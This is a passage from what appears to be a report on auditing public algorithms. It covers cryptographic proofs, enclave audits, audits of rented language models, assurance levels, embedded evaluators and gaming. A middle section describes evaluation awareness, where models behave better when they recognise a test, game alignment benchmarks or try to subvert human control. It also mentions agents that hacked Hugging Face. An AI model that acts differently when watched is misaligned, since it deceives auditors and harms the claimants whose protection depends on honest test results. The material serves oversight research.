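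To make the proof, software turns the calculation into a long series of equations. The agency must then show that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, by answering mathematical challenges it cannot predict. If any step of the calculation were false, the answers would almost certainly fail the check. The answers reveal nothing about the numbers except that they satisfy the equations. A claimant could use such a proof to confirm that the agency had scored them with the same model as everyone else.

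*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a similar system for secret surveillance orders in the United States. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove that these are consistent with one another. They would also calculate joint statistics without sharing individual cases. The public could then check how the courts use these powers without alerting the targets of an investigation.

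The same technique can prove a result about a whole group of people. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested it on US mortgage applications from 2022, aiming to prove the gap between two groups' approval rates without revealing the bank's model or its customers' data. A single proof failed beyond a few thousand records, so they divided 32,768 records into 32 batches and proved each separately. Each proof took less than four seconds, and the combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. A second set of proofs, on how well the model's predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, took about 15 seconds per batch.

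Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of model and that the software they used could not handle gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for data such as benefit claims. They also drew the records using a fixed, published code. In a real audit, the code would have to be unpredictable until the bank had committed to its data, so that the bank could not choose favourable records.

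*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests large language models in the order that Luck and colleagues recommend. The supplier commits to the model, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the supplier proves how well the committed model did on them. The measure can be a gap between two groups. *zkLLMPoT* does not prove how the supplier trained the model, which would take far longer to prove.

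Other systems do cover training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one called ZkAudit. The supplier first commits to its training data and model, and proves that the model was trained on those data. Auditors can later ask questions about either and receive answers with proofs. This could help an auditor check a supplier's claim that it never used nationality to train the benefits model.

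The computing resources a proof needs depend on the size of the model and on what the proof covers. The measurements below come from Liang and colleagues and two other papers, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Hardware and inputs varied between the papers, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. A token is a word or part of a word.

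| System | What it proves | Parameters in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | One image classification | 15 million | 88 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | One token of a language model's output | 8 billion | 150 seconds |
| zkLLM | One run of a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | One run of a language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
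| Kaizen | One step of training an image model | 10 million | 882 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than making one, and takes under half a second for zkLLMPoT. The 131 seconds given for making a zkLLMPoT proof is the sum of separate measurements for the main parts of the calculation, so a complete run could take longer. The supplier also has to commit to the model beforehand, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters but only has to be done once.

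*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. Making the commitment takes about six milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes some of the model's parameters and intermediate values, so a supplier that wants to keep everything secret may not accept it.

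A proof about an audit test does not cover later decisions, each of which needs its own proof. Proving every decision could be practical for a small scoring model, but if an 8-billion-parameter model summarises claimants' letters, proving one 300-token summary would take about 12.5 hours at zkPyTorch's speed. The agency could instead prove only a random sample of its answers, which the auditor picks after the agency has committed to them.

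### Tests inside sealed hardware

Special hardware offers a faster way to keep the model secret. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this feature:

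1. The enclave starts a published program, and both the supplier and the auditor check the attestation.
2. The supplier sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test program and test cases the same way. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. It signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.
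4. When the model goes into service, another enclave compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and refuses to run a different model. Every answer comes with a signed statement that users can check.

The fourth step extends the audit to everyday use, which a commitment alone can't do. If an agency that adopted this step replaced the model, it would have to either stop the service or give answers without a valid signature.

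Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Amazon cloud computers with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory, and it scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
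| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores without one. *Attestable Audits* also says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave. The prices in the table show that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times.

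Even the prototype would be affordable for some public services. It would write the 300-token summary of a claimant's letter in under three minutes for less than two cents. A zero-knowledge proof with a model of about the same size would take 12.5 hours. A conventional benefits model is far smaller and would need neither compression nor a graphics processor.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Uddin and colleagues point out that researchers have broken into enclaves before, whereas a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics and does not depend on any manufacturer. An auditor could run the same test on hardware from several companies and compare the results. That would make a false result less likely but give attackers more chances to steal the model, since one weak enclave would be enough.

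For most public algorithms, a government would get more from giving its auditors the right to copy the model than from building a system of proofs or enclaves. Those systems are more useful where the auditors' right does not extend to the supplier, or where claimants and journalists want to check the agency themselves.

### What matching versions cannot settle

Australia's Robodebt system would probably have passed a replay, because it was designed to average incomes. Checking which version is in use cannot reveal that a rule is unlawful or that the data are false. Auditors have to trace some inputs to their source, such as by comparing the income in the model with a claimant's payslips.

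Uddin and colleagues found a data problem of this kind in their mortgage records. The software treated a placeholder code in one field as a real number, which distorted the measured gap between groups and caused some proofs to fail. They noticed the error because the proofs failed, but a less extreme value could have produced valid proofs of a wrong figure. They corrected the data using a published cleaning rule, which an auditor could check.

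Records can also be genuine but incomplete. In the survey that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, the software stopped reading a page after about eight million bytes. It recorded a correct fingerprint of the part it had read, which a reader could easily have mistaken for one of the whole page. They recommend that every important record state whether the reading was complete, which population it covers, and what it leaves out and why. For the benefits model, the log should state whether it includes paper claims and claims that staff entered by hand after a system failure.

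Finally, staff may make decisions outside the system. A manager might keep a private spreadsheet of suspicious claimants, or an investigator might open a case after a tip from a neighbour. Neither would appear in the model's log. The auditor can look for such cases by comparing the log with the agency's other records. If the model flagged 2,000 claims but the agency opened 2,600 investigations, at least 600 investigations began some other way. The auditor should ask who started them and why, and check whether they affect one group more than others.

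## Systems built on general-purpose models from outside suppliers

An auditor needs a copy of a model to rerun its decisions or fingerprint it. An agency that rents a large language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has no copy to supply, because the model runs on the company's computers and the agency sends it text and gets text back.

Suppose the benefits agency uses a rented model to summarise claimants' letters. The agency's standing instructions limit each summary to 100 words, and a search tool lets the model look up the claimant's earlier letters. An official reads the summary, opens the original if something seems odd, and decides the claim.

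The auditor general can read those instructions but can't inspect the model's parameters, and the supplier may change the system without telling the agency. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They point out that behaviour can change even when the model stays the same, for example if the supplier relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. Two claimants who send identical letters could therefore get summaries from different models. Suppliers also make special versions for some customers, including government agencies, which may have different safeguards. A published test of the public product may therefore describe a system the agency doesn't use.

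### Dividing the audit between supplier and agency

Much of what happens to claimants depends on the agency's own choices, which the auditor can examine without the supplier's help.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, filters and updates | Supplier | Submit queries, read the supplier's documents and outside assessments, repeat a set of tests after each update |
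| Standing instructions | Agency | Read them, change one at a time and compare the results |
| Data and search tool | Agency, sometimes with another supplier | Check whether the tool finds the right letters for every group of claimants |
| Permissions | Agency | List everything the system can change without an official's approval |
| Human review | Agency | Insert faulty summaries and count how many officials notice |

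To find out where a fault comes from, the auditor can add the parts one by one. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 real letters that mention an illness and counts how many summaries leave it out, with these invented results:

| What the auditor tests | Illness missing |
|---|---|
| The model with a plain request for a summary | 2% |
| The model with the agency's instructions | 7% |
| The same, with the search tool | 8% |
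| The same, after an official's review | 6% |

Most of the omissions come from the word limit, which the agency could change in an afternoon. Officials catch only a quarter of the omissions, because a summary that leaves out an illness looks normal. An assessor who tested only the supplier's model would have reported an omission rate of 2%.

The auditor still has to test the complete system, because parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. Brundage and colleagues add that strong controls can keep a risky model safe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that testing only the model in an AI agent can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

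The agency still can't answer some questions, such as whether the model has rare but serious faults and how the supplier protects claimants' letters on its servers. Rare faults matter more when the system can act without approval, because a model that misreads a letter and stops a payment does more harm than one that gives an official a poor summary.

### The rules on using other people's work

Few audit institutions could assess a large language model themselves, and if 20 agencies rent the same one, 20 separate assessments would be wasteful. Public auditors may use another party's work, but ISSAI 100 requires evidence that the party is competent and independent and that the work is of good quality. The US Yellow Book also requires auditors to consider whether the scope and timing of the work suit their own audit. Auditors can read the other party's plans and working papers or repeat some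 of the tests. The more their conclusion depends on the other party's work, the more evidence they need.

Existing assessments of large models do not fit these rules well. METR, a non-profit that is one of the best-known assessors of the most advanced AI models, explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that auditing is possible yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so auditors lack criteria to assess against.

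The publications that METR lists also cover different subjects, such as sabotage, automated AI research and weaknesses in companies' monitoring. The auditor general could not learn from them whether a model summarises letters in broken English as accurately as letters in fluent English. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies during one month. It is useful background on a supplier, but the benefits agency would be using a different product at a later date.

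### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an assessment of an AI company. Higher levels require more access and cover more of the company.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
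| 2. Moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
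| 4. Very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Only the fourth level would rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. For now, they recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

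A public auditor who relies on an assessment at either of the lower levels therefore also relies on the supplier's honesty, and should tell readers so. At the first level, assessors largely take the company's statements at face value. If a finding depends on those statements, the assessment is too weak to support reasonable assurance, the higher of INTOSAI's two levels of assurance.

If 20 agencies each commissioned a first-level assessment of the same model, they would pay $6 million to $12 million in total. One shared assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and leave money for testing what each agency has built around the model.

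### Assessors inside AI companies

In late 2026, two leading suppliers began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

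METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

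Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess OpenAI's work under agreements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. The details differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms on redaction and on conversations with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

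The six-day outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was much more limited. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the breach.

| Assessment | Staff and time | What the company may have redacted | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Anthropic decides what falls into a category |
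| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
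| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | Any non-public information | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model involved |

The six-day investigation still produced a 91-page report, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research, which carried out the work with METR, says the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how much damage the attack did, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. A public auditor would want to ask all of these questions. OpenAI had the right to redact but seems to have used it sparingly. According to the investigators' summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,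 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the summary explicitly notes.

The new arrangements allow more time and access, but critics say OpenAI has not kept the promise of "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made to outside evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

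Outside assessors with this kind of access can publicly disagree with the companies they assess. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it reviewed were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one described in October. An auditor therefore needs to check the terms of each report, even when the same assessor reviews the same company again.

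Under the Yellow Book's conditions, the auditor general could not rely heavily on Transluce's forthcoming report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supports its independence, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. The biggest obstacle is that the auditor general could not check the work, because the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and outsiders see only the published version. Governments that buy from these companies could require access to unredacted reports in their contracts.

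Public auditors should be even more cautious with Goodfire's work and treat it like in-house testing by the supplier. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how the model behaves. A model may recognise an invented letter as a test because the letter is unusually tidy or because every sentence leads up to one planted fact. The effect resembles that of Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, but it can occur without anyone at the supplier intending it.

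Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among three reasons why outsiders need to test more than the final version of a model. Cotra raises the related doubt that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

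Evaluation awareness makes an apparent improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor repeats a test on a new version of a model. The new version misbehaves less often than the old one, but its output also identifies the scenario as a test more often. The improvement may be real, or the new version may misbehave less only because it is more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of cases in which a model makes a certain mistake when it does not recognise a test, s the share when it does, and a the proportion of test cases it recognises. The auditor will measure

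m = a·s + (1 − a)·r

Suppose a model leaves out important facts in 4% of ordinary letters but in only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the test letters, the auditor will measure 3.3%. If the next version recognises 80% of them and is otherwise the same, the auditor will measure 1.2%. The new version looks almost three times better, although claimants get the same service as before. Testing more letters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

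Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model might misbehave in a test when nothing seems to be at stake. An auditor could check for this by repeating the test and telling the model that the people affected are real. If the model misbehaved just as often, the behaviour would be harder to dismiss as harmless role-play.

Apollo Research studies serious misconduct, such as attempts to subvert human control. The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use may be smaller in routine work such as summarising letters, where there is less reason for its behaviour to change. Auditors should measure this difference for each system they audit.

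### Testing without announcing the test

The agency's logs offer the best protection against a model behaving differently under test, because they contain summaries the system wrote for real decisions, when no test was under way. The auditor can draw a random sample of these summaries, have people read the original letters, and count the omissions. The work is slow, and a random sample will contain few examples of rare problems, so the auditor will still need some invented or altered letters.

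Test letters should look like the letters the agency usually receives, with spelling mistakes, missing pages and irrelevant complaints. The auditor can start from real letters and change one detail, such as the claimant's nationality. Replacing every name with "Person A" protects privacy but could reveal the test, so realistic false names are better. The letters should go through the agency's normal system, mixed with ordinary work, because a separate test account may have different settings. They need the same legal permission and payment safeguards as invented claims submitted on the public website.

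The auditor can then compare the test letters with similar letters from the log. If 3% of the test summaries leave out an illness but 6% of the logged ones do, the test conditions may be making the system look more accurate than it is in use. The auditor should report 6% as the rate in use and investigate the difference. If the two rates are close, the results of tests for rarer problems are also more credible, though not certain.

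Sending tests through a rented model also shows the test cases to the supplier. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the audited company cannot observe the tests. Until suppliers offer these, the auditor should keep some cases in reserve and stop using those that the supplier has seen often. If the auditor uses another AI model to mark the summaries, that model should come from a different family than the rented one.

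### Expiry dates and retests

An audit of a rented model can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding list the assumptions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For the letter system, the auditor general could write that the finding on omissions applies to a named model version with the instructions in force on a certain date. It would lapse if any of the following happened:

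- The supplier replaced the model or changed its filters or routing.
- The agency changed its instructions, connected a new tool or used the summaries for a new kind of decision.
- Regular tests showed a change larger than a limit set in advance.
- Twelve months passed.

If the supplier offers dated versions of the model, the agency should use one of them instead of accepting every update automatically. Its contract should also require advance notice of changes, so that it can test the new version before the old one is withdrawn. Cryptographic proofs could show that the supplier has not swapped the model, but they are still too slow for routine use on models this large.

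A supplier may not announce every change, so the agency also needs regular tests. One method is a statistical signature, a profile of how a model typically responds, which Brundage and colleagues include at their second level. It helps auditors confirm that the deployed model matches the audited one. The agency could also summarise 1,000 test letters every month and compare the omission rate between months. If the rate is about 3%, a difference of less than roughly 1.5 percentage points between two months could be due to chance, so a rise to 4% would justify running more letters and a rise to 5% would call for an investigation.

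If the whole audit expired with every small update, the agency might never have a valid one, or might put off security fixes to keep it valid. The auditor can avoid this by setting different expiry rules for different findings. A finding that officials rarely open the original letters can stay valid after a model update, since it concerns the agency's working habits. A finding on how many summaries omit an illness expires, but the agency can renew it by repeating that one test under the auditor's supervision. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a wider review.

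The agency also needs a plan for the time between expiry and retest. It could keep the old version running, have officials read every letter in full, or stop using the summaries for decisions that could take away someone's benefit. The auditor should check that the plan works before the first update arrives, because an agency that has reassigned the staff who used to read the letters may be unable to resume that work.

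## Reporting, publication and follow-up

Readers can tell that a finding has expired only if the audit report states which version of the system it covers. If the auditor general reports that a benefits model treats nationalities equally, a member of parliament should also be able to find out whose claims the auditor tested and what the agency refused to hand over.

### What the report must contain

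INTOSAI's standard for compliance audits, *ISSAI 4000* (2019), lists the required parts of a report. When the auditor does the measuring, the report must include the subject and limits of the audit, the criteria, the methods, the findings, the conclusions and, where appropriate, recommendations and the agency's replies. When the auditor checks the agency's own measurements, the report must also give the period covered and the level of assurance. In the first kind of report, the auditor may leave the level of assurance implicit. A lay reader then has to guess how thorough the audit was, so a standard for public algorithms should require the auditor to state the level of assurance.

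A report could include everything on INTOSAI's list without naming the software version. For the benefits model, the report should open with a summary like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, threshold 0.7, in use January to June, with the file's fingerprint |
| Access received | Code, parameters, logs, results of random investigations |
| Access refused | The supplier's own test results |
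| Sample | 2,000 honest claimants of each nationality, drawn by the auditor |
| Criterion | A gap in false positive rates of at most one percentage point, set by law |
| Checks against manipulation | 299 past decisions rerun, 50 log entries compared with claimants' letters, no mismatches |
| Conclusion | Does not comply (reasonable assurance) |
| Expires | After any change of version or threshold, or after 12 months |

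The findings need the same precision. A vague one might read:

> The model performs well overall, although it may flag some groups more often. The agency should continue to monitor fairness.

A well-formed finding from the same audit would read:

> Version 4.2 flagged 60 of 2,000 honest claimants of nationality B (3%) and 20 of 2,000 of nationality A (1%). The gap of two percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.9) exceeds the legal limit of one point. Removing the field for foreign bank accounts halved the gap in a test. The agency should bring the gap within the limit by 1 March, when the auditor will repeat the test on new claims.

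Unlike the vague finding, the well-formed one lets the agency dispute the sample or the arithmetic, and lets parliament ask in March whether the gap has closed. It also leaves the agency to choose the remedy, because *ISSAI 4000* warns auditors against recommendations so detailed that they take over management's role.

### When evidence is missing

An auditor who finds a breach, or cannot get enough evidence, has to modify the opinion. The wording depends on whether the problem is material (serious enough to matter to readers) and whether it is also pervasive (affecting the subject as a whole).

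| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a breach | Qualified opinion: the system complies except for a named breach | Adverse opinion: the system does not comply |
| The auditor lacked evidence | Qualified opinion: the system complies except for a named gap in the evidence | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

If one regional office could not produce its case files, the auditor general might give a qualified opinion on the benefits model. If the agency withheld the log of all decisions, the auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

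An agency that expects an adverse opinion may prefer to withhold the log, because a disclaimer of opinion sounds like a technical difficulty. The standard wording of a disclaimer is the same whether a fire destroyed the records or an official refused to release them. The auditor should report who refused to release what, when and why, and which question the auditor could not answer as a result. The law could further discourage refusals by treating any resulting disclaimer as a failed audit.

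Auditors normally use these standard opinions when the agency did the measuring. In other audits, the auditor can give the conclusion as answers to specific questions, and might leave out of the report any questions they could not answer. A standard should require the auditor to list every question in the audit plan, including the unanswered ones.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting information about an audit. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each of these, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of the results. The card can be a separate document or part of an existing report.

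The researchers checked what 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025 disclosed. Only seven specified the access or other resources the evaluators had. Three gave details of how people were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the AI rather than the evaluators. None stated what would make its results obsolete. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources.

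Developers wrote many of the reports, which concerned general AI models, so the figures may not apply to public auditors. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may still be unable to verify what a card says. A card for a public algorithm should also have an entry for checks against manipulation, which is not among the six subjects.

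### Can people use a published report to game the algorithm?

Most of the contents of a detailed report would not help people beat the algorithm, though agencies often object that publishing one would teach them how. A claimant planning fraud gains nothing from knowing the false positive rate for nationality B or the size of the sample. The objection applies mainly to the data fields, their weights and the threshold.

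*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to estimate. If an insurer judges health by a fitness tracker, a customer games the algorithm by strapping the tracker to a dog, but not by taking up running. People can also game an algorithm by avoiding assessment, giving false information or flooding the system with misleading cases.

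For gaming to be worthwhile, a person must be able to change the data at a cost lower than the expected gain. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, add that the change harms society only if it makes the data a worse guide to what the decision-maker wants to know. On this reasoning, the effect of publication differs between data fields:

| Data field | Can people change it? | Likely effect of publishing that it counts |
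|---|---|---|
| Age, past convictions | No | No gaming |
| Good behaviour in prison | Yes, with effort | More of the behaviour the state wants |
| Day of the week on which a claim arrives | Yes, at no cost | Gaming |
| Assets that claimants report themselves | Yes, by lying | Gaming, unless the agency checks |

Prisoners can respond to a rule that rewards good behaviour only if they know about it. Some might behave well only until the decision is made, but many of the other factors in tools that predict reoffending, such as postcode or drug addiction, are very hard to change. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that models with many data fields are hard to game, because a person may have to change several of them at once. But an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, so a trick that works once can work thousands of times.

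### What happened when people learned the rules

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how disclosing a model's decision rule affects its performance, in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and they could earn money if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by an average of 23%. The reduction was only about 8% for models that took account of how hard each habit was to change. Sending more texts, for example, is easier than receiving more calls. Phone habits are unusually easy to change and the participants had a direct incentive to try, so the loss should be smaller for a tool that relies on age and criminal record.

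Keeping an eligibility formula secret does not necessarily prevent gaming. In 2015, Indonesia's government surveyed 25 million households to decide who should get benefits, and in randomly selected provinces it added a question about flat-screen televisions. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, found that about six months later, households in those provinces were 15% less likely to report owning one in an unrelated government survey. Television sales had not fallen, so people were almost certainly hiding their televisions, even though the formula was secret and did not use the answer. The difference had disappeared a year later.

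In Colombia, families with a poverty score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. After municipal officials received the formula in 1997, the number of families just above 47 dropped sharply relative to the number at or just below it. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for groups of families in the same municipality with almost identical answers in the same month, and found that 97% of these families scored below 47. The drop at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some local politicians traded eligibility for votes, though claimants may also have lied. Hiding the formula from the public would not have stopped officials who had it for their work, but an auditor could have found the duplicated answers.

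### The costs of secrecy and the value of checks

Computer scientists study such responses under the name strategic classification. An early paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015), calls secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, though it accepts that some systems may need secrecy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define a "price of opacity":

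price of opacity = error rate when people have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Publishing a decision rule can make decisions more accurate. When the rule is secret, people may guess it wrongly and make the wrong changes, so some who deserve a favourable decision fall just short of it. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer acquaintances to learn from. Publishing can also make decisions less accurate. The model behind these results assumes that the institution has already designed its rule to withstand gaming, and an agency that has not done so may lose accuracy by publishing. An agency could also disclose only part of its rule, although *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that an institution may sometimes do better by revealing all of it.

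An agency can also make lying less attractive by checking what people report. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, calculate the full cost of faking a data field as

c + pΔ

where c is the effort of faking it, p is the probability of detection, and Δ is the difference between succeeding and being caught. In their example, overstating one's assets to get a loan takes an effort of 0.2, Δ is 2, and qualifying honestly costs 0.6. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so it pays. At 40% it costs 1.0, and the applicant does better to qualify honestly. The break-even point is 20%.

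This is a theoretical result, and the right level of checking for a benefits agency would depend on local facts. The paper also warns against checking as much as possible, because checks sometimes lead to false accusations. An institution that does not bear the harm of these accusations will tend to prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for society as a whole.

Before an agency withholds a data field from a public report, it should have to show that people could easily change the field, that such changes would make decisions worse, and that the agency could not reasonably check the answers.

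### The full report and the public version

The usual compromise is to give parliament or the regulator a full report and publish a version with narrow omissions. For the benefits model, the public version could leave out the exact threshold and the weight of a field that claimants can easily falsify. For the Dutch police system iTrechter, it could leave out the profiles that describe suspicious driving but still include the number of profiles, how often they produce hits and how many hits lead officers to a crime.

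The auditor, not the agency, should decide what to omit after hearing the agency's and supplier's objections, as the Mexico Declaration's principle on the content of reports implies. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers' interests only partly match society's. A decision-maker can respond to gaming by building a better algorithm, but may find secrecy cheaper. If the agency still disagrees with the auditor, it should have a short period to ask a judge to rule, and the rest of the report should come out in the meantime.

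The public version of the report should mark each omission and give a reason and a date for reconsidering it. The auditor should also confirm that the omissions do not make the conclusion misleading. The public version should always include the conclusion, the level of assurance, any refusal of access, and error rates by group, except where a group is so small that its figures would identify people. A court may still order the release of more. Members of parliament who receive the full version also need technical help to question it, or few of them will notice what is missing from the public one.

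### How often governments act on recommendations

Publication puts pressure on an agency but does not oblige it to change anything. Under *ISSAI 4000*, auditors decide when follow-up is appropriate, and they may report again if the agency has done too little. Some audit institutions with judicial powers can issue binding decisions, but most have to persuade agencies to act.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *71% of our recommendations lead to action* (2023) gives one of the clearer pictures of the results. It tracks 513 recommendations from 2017 to 2022, on all subjects:

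| What ministers did | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Kept a promise to act | 33% |
| Were still carrying out a promise | 17% |
| Took other action | 21% |
| Took no action | 29% |

The 71% in the title therefore includes unfinished work, and an action may not have solved the problem. A promise to act is even weaker evidence that a problem has been solved. In an earlier count, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) reported that ministers had promised to act on 366 of 590 recommendations (62%) since 2015, and that the share had fallen sharply since 2018.

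Newer figures are harder to find because the Netherlands Court of Audit (2025) did not publish a separate monitor that year. It asked ministries to report their own progress on recommendations from 2021 and 2023, and put the answers in an internal database to use in other work such as budget letters. None of these rates is specific to algorithms. A ministry can also report in good faith that it has "improved monitoring" of a model whose false alarms have not changed.

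### Deadlines and the power to suspend

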